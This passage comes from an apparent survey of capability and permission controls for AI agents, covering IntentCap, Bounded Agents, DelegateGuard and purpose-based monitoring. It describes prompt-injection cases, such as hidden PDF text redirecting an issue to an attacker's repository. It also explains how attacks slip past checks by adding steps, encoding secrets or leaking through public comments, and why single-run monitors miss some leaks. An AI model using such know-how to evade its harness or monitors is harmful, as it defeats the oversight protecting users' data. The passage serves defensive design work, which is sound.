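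| A tool call stays within the agent's scope | A run-time check in the harness, gateway or primitive | The check, the policy, and the record of which agent made the call |
| A sub-agent receives no more than the ceiling | A comparison at each delegation | The comparison and whoever set the ceiling |
| A command and the programs it starts stay within permitted files and addresses | A sandbox | The operating system and the sandbox's actual settings |
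| A remote service acts only on authorized requests | A gateway that alone holds the credential, or a check by the service | The gateway or service, the secrecy of its keys, and the absence of other valid credentials |
| Spending stays under the cap | Run-time arithmetic | The price estimate and the provider's usage reports |
| Authority ends on time | A check of the clock at each use | The clock and the machine that reads it |
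| Running time reveals little about a secret | Fixed response times and limits on repeated runs | The choice of limits and the accuracy of the delays |

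## Misuse of authority that was properly granted

Even if every check in an agent system works and no agent can bypass one, agents can still do harm with the authority they have. The grant may be wider than the task, as when an agent that has to summarize the issues in one repository holds a token that also covers fifty others. An agent that may read confidential documents and email people outside the company can combine these permissions to leak a document. A support agent that may look up customers' addresses to send replacement parts can use the same lookup to build an advertising list, which is a permitted action for the wrong purpose. The three attacks that succeeded against CapScope also stayed within the task's ceiling.

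### Choosing the initial grant

GitHub, the code-hosting service, is an example of why people grant agents too much authority. A classic access token for repositories lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. The agent needs just two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a reported attack that exploited the extra access. A malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token limited to reading one repository would have stopped this, but the user's next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

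In conventional software, a developer can work out which permissions a program needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent often has no such developer, only a user who types a request and may know little about security. The user can start with a narrow grant and approve additions one at a time, but people soon stop reading the requests. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, though this alone doesn't show carelessness because most of the requests are probably harmless. The company's controlled study is more worrying. Its 1,053 paid testers caught a dangerous command disguised as a routine prompt 13.6 percent of the time, and about 5 percent after fifty or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught 89 percent. Anthropic published these figures to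 justify making that reviewer the default, so an independent repetition would be useful.

Fixed rules and models that read the request are the main alternatives. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared them on 600 invented tasks for a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. Each permission carried a weight from 1 to 3 for how dangerous it was. Giving every agent only the permissions of its department removed 27.9 percent of the total weight, compared with granting everything. Adding a model that predicted the permissions for each task raised this to 84.4 percent. These percentages also count permissions that the system wrongly removed, so they have to be read alongside the errors on the 100 test tasks:

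| Method | Tasks with an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a needed permission | Average weight of unneeded permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts and a simple classifier | 33% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42% | 11% | 1.12 |
| RoBERTa-large, a small model trained on 500 tasks | 23% | 21% | 0.63 |

An unneeded permission may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. A missing permission doesn't help an attacker, but it causes the task to fail or the user to get another prompt. Reducing one error can greatly increase the other. When Noyan loosened Claude Haiku's thresholds as far as the test allowed, the share of tasks with every permission they needed rose from 89 to 90 percent, while the average weight of unneeded permissions rose from 1.12 to 2.88.

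Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10 percent of tasks without a permission they needed and have a precision of at least 0.90 (roughly, nine in ten granted permissions are needed). No configuration met both conditions. Part of the problem was that the list of permissions used one label for reading both harmless and sensitive data in a database. As a result, that permission accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants from the trained model at its recommended setting. Splitting such permissions would probably help more than a better model. A model that reads the request will also grant too much if an attacker has altered the text.

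### IntentCap: deciding who may fill in each field

A system can also let a model propose the grant and restrict which sources each part of the proposal can come from. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) does this in a system called IntentCap. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue in the GitHub repository `org/proj`. Hidden text in a PDF tells the agent to create the issue in `attacker/repo` instead. A list of permitted tools wouldn't prevent this, because the user did ask the agent to create an issue.

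IntentCap divides the agent's input into four sources, each of which may supply only certain fields of a capability:

| Source | What it may supply | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Goal, selected objects, destinations, approvals | The two PDFs and `org/proj` |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Extract, save, report |
| Tool schemas | The form of the call and the scope of its credentials | The call that creates an issue |
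| Results at run time | Observed values | The contents of the tables |

A language model combines these into a lease, here a short-lived capability for a particular operation, with its arguments, budget, expiry and delegation depth. The lease for the issue permits one use, and its repository field must come with a pointer to where the model found `org/proj` in the user's request. Before the harness creates the issue, ordinary code checks that pointer and confirms that the lease is no broader than the user's authority, so the model doesn't have to be trusted to propose a safe lease. A lease for `attacker/repo` fails because the user never mentioned that repository.

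Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. It also covered all 3,813 harmless reference actions in a test modelled on customer-service tasks. When they treated all four sources as one trusted source, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94 percent. This shows that keeping the sources separate provided most of the protection in these tests. But the events were recorded in advance, and they leave to future work live attacks and attackers who adapt to the system, for instance by getting text labelled with the wrong source.

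The rule can also be too strict for ordinary requests. If a user asks an agent to reply to whoever sent an email, the address has to come from the email, which IntentCap allows only if the user has authorized that way of choosing the recipient. The PDFs may still supply the text of the issue, so if they contain something confidential and `org/proj` is public, the agent can publish it through a lease that passes every check.

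### Permitted actions that combine into a harmful one

To prevent harmful combinations of actions, a harness has to keep a record of earlier actions. *Bounded Agents* does this with the session-wide list of forbidden pairs described earlier. The proof that this works assumes that every harmful outcome needs both actions of at least one pair in the list $X$. Suppose that a permitted sequence caused such an outcome. The sequence would contain both actions of some pair $(t_i, t_j) \in X$. When the agent requested the later action, the earlier one would already have been in the session's history, so the harness would have refused the request. Therefore, no permitted sequence can cause the outcome.

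Besides a complete list and checks that run one at a time, which the account of pooled permissions already required, the proof needs a list that stays fixed during the session. *Bounded Agents* lets the declared task exempt some pairs before the session starts. The list in force is then

$$X_{\text{eff}} = X \setminus O(\Psi),$$

where $\Psi$ is the declaration and $O(\Psi)$ the pairs it exempts. An agent that has to read private reports and email them to an auditor needs such an exemption. An attacker can then use the same pair, and the harness has to rely on its other checks, such as the permitted recipients.

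Some attacks avoid every forbidden pair by adding a step. An agent can read a secret, write it to a shared file, and send the file through an internal channel. The harness catches this only if the list also contains that sequence of three actions. The lists in the tests were fairly short, with 3 to 9 pairs and up to 8 longer sequences for each domain.

The experiment inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the test of the checks didn't depend on a model's resistance to manipulation. Across 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, the checks reduced the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out from between 75 and 100 percent to zero. The rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for destructive attacks and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries. The last two reductions came mostly from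 a separate check of each action against the declared task.

Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used a type of action that the task itself needed. For example, the harness can't distinguish a false calendar entry from a real one if both count as writing to the calendar. The other four read files and then deleted them, and that pair of actions wasn't on the list. A list of pairs also can't prevent harm that takes only one permitted action. Of 510 such cases from InjecAgent, 60.4 percent succeeded. In another benchmark, the harness let through 60 of 200 stealthy attacks because two types of tool, including one called `DataExfiltrationTool`, counted as writing rather than sending.

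A harness that forbids an agent from holding two permissions together can block legitimate tasks that would never use both. Noyan applied three forbidden pairs to all the permissions a department's agents were allowed, as might happen if the model that predicts permissions failed. The rules blocked 6 percent of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22 percent in security and 31 percent in data analysis. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions. Noyan concludes that a harness should check such rules when an agent acts, as *Bounded Agents* does, but did not test this.

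*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a stricter rule based on an agent's past access. Once an agent has had access to both untrusted text and private data, it can't get permission to write anywhere public for the rest of the session, even after its access to the data has ended, because the data may still be in the model's input. The rule is safer when nobody can see exactly what the agent read, but it blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository. No experiment has tested the proposal, so it's unknown how much legitimate work the rule would block.

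Repeating a permitted action can also do harm. For example, an assistant may disclose a few calendar entries at a time until it has revealed more than the user agreed to. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) tested two models on such a task. Qwen3-30B exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. Checking each action against the declared purpose left 20 violations, while checking the total disclosed left none and blocked no harmless runs. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a check, so how often this happens depends heavily on the model.

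### DelegateGuard: purposes, labels and destinations

In Tran-Truong and colleagues' system, each grant specifies its holder as well as the purpose, data labels, operations and destinations that DelegateGuard compares at each delegation. The monitor checks every action against all of these fields. It also refuses the action if anyone has revoked a grant further up the chain.

DelegateGuard catches misuse that a list of permitted destinations misses. In five tests, an agent sent the wrong data to a destination on the list. In five others, it sent permitted data after the user had cancelled the task. The list allowed all ten actions, and DelegateGuard blocked them. The monitor was needed, at least with small models. When attackers' instructions reached the models, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44 of 45. DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals.

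Tran-Truong and colleagues then wrote 26 attacks, most of which tried to stay within the grant. Some misused the text of the purpose, some omitted data labels, and some passed secrets through shared memory or a permitted destination that outsiders could see:

| Defence | Attacks that leaked a secret, of 26 | Legitimate actions blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
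| Rules on where labelled data may go | 3 | 0 |
| Scan of outgoing text for the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

As in the earlier workflow tests, the leaks through DelegateGuard all went into public code-review comments. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any monitor that ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends is open to such leaks. When the agent may use a public destination, a harmless comment and one containing the secret can have the same holder, purpose, label, operation and destination, so a monitor that permits the first must also permit the second.

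Scanning the text closes this gap, but the scan in the experiment also stopped four of the five legitimate messages, because the user was supposed to receive the secret. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining the approaches, which seems right if the harness scans only what goes to public destinations, so that messages to the user get through. An attacker could still try to reword or encode the secret to evade the scan.

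The purpose field did little to stop the attacks in these tests. The agent declares the purpose of each action, so an attacker who controls the agent can declare any purpose the grant accepts, as with AgentCap's declared intents. The attacks that manipulated the purpose strings failed because the labels and destinations still limited the agent.

### Verifying a purpose or recording it

When a user asks for a calendar to be shared "to schedule a meeting", a system can attach that purpose to the grant. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns each request into a similar record, a short-lived certificate that can make a tool unavailable when the request doesn't justify using it. The certificate is evidence for one decision and doesn't prove that later uses of the data fit the purpose. Proving that is much harder, as Pandey and colleagues show with a scheduling assistant.

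The assistant may reveal when its user is free, but the reasons why the user is busy must not affect what it says. Suppose that it offers 10:00 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and 11:00 when the same slot is a confidential job interview. The user is free at both times, so neither message looks wrong. Yet someone who knows the pattern can learn about the interview. For any two runs $t$ and $t'$, the policy requires

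$$\mathrm{low}(t) = \mathrm{low}(t') \,\wedge\, D(\mathrm{hi}(t)) = D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t)) = \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t')).$$

$\mathrm{low}$ stands for the purpose and other ordinary inputs, and $\mathrm{hi}$ for the sensitive context. $D$ keeps only what the purpose allows the agent to use, here whether each slot is free. $\mathrm{obs}$ is what the agent discloses, and $\alpha$ keeps the parts that matter to the policy, such as the times the agent offers. If two runs agree on everything the agent may use, they must also agree on those parts of what it discloses.

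A single run always satisfies this rule because it is consistent with itself. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it misses every violation, however good the model behind it. Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the scheduling example step by step. Eight approved every step in all 30 trials, and the ninth objected in three, about as rarely as it objected to harmless runs. When shown both runs together, eight models found the problem every time and Llama-4-Maverick found it in 17 of 30 trials.

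The result concerns information that influences a choice without appearing in the output. It doesn't cover every sense of purpose. For example, if a label on the data rules out advertising, a monitor doesn't need to compare runs to block the data from going to an advertising service. Even comparing two runs shows only that the choice differed. The agent might have been breaking a tie at random, and if the model's output varies on the same input, the comparison gives statistical evidence at best.

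A designer can accept false alarms, compare runs during operation, or audit the agent beforehand. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling runs and found no leak, which is compatible with a leak rate of up to 3.7 percent. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but on inspection they found that both conditions offered the same times and the software had counted a difference in wording. Comparing runs therefore requires deciding in advance which differences matter, which can take a lot of human judgement in realistic workflows.

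Prevention is simpler where possible. If the harness gives the assistant only the free and busy times, the reasons for the busy times can't influence its choice. TACIT's `Classified` wrapper similarly keeps secret text from the model. But the agent then can't use the hidden information even when it would help, for example to avoid placing a meeting right after a long interview.

Some tasks need the full information, but the harness can still limit what the agent keeps afterward. *Purpose IR* (2026) separates the authority to use information for a result from the authority to keep it. An agent might read a customer's whole file to answer a question but save only the answer. The rest of the file then can't affect later tasks, although the answer can still depend on information it shouldn't.

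### Whether capabilities should carry purpose

Designers disagree about how much a capability should specify. Some favor simple capabilities because a person can read them and a short program can check them. *Bounded Agents* is close to this position. It compares actions with a declared task, but it leaves the detailed arguments of each call to other mechanisms and doesn't try to determine whether a permitted action is the right one. Adding a purpose to a capability can also create false confidence, because a reviewer may think the harness enforces the purpose when it is only a string the agent chose.

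If the capability doesn't encode purpose, a person or a monitor has to judge it. The 13.6 percent catch rate suggests that people approving one action at a time are a poor safeguard. A model is better at spotting dangerous commands, but somebody has to decide which questions need its judgement and which ordinary code can check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that models can't be trusted to decide this themselves, because they tended to classify criteria that required judgement as checkable by code. The main test used 73 criteria from one credit agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the paper's conclusion that people should decide in advance is sensible.

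The argument for richer capabilities is that naming only a tool and a resource leaves out too much of what an agent does. Sending an email can be helpful or disastrous depending on its contents and who chose the recipient. In the tests of IntentCap and DelegateGuard, simpler checks allowed actions that used the right tool with the wrong data or destination. Pandey and colleagues add that without such limits, safety depends on the model's behaviour, which may change with the next version.

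Much of the disagreement comes from using "purpose" to mean several things. A harness can record where a piece of data came from, what label it has, and whether the user named its destination. Comparing these facts with a grant is quick; DelegateGuard's check takes one or two millionths of a second. Including them in capabilities seems worthwhile wherever someone can keep the labels accurate. But an agent can state any reason for an action, and the harness has no independent record to compare it with.

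A stated reason is still worth logging. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace an agent's actions to whoever authorized them and to contest those actions afterwards. If the support agent logged "send one replacement part" as its reason for four thousand address lookups, a customer or an auditor would have good grounds for a complaint, even though every lookup was permitted.
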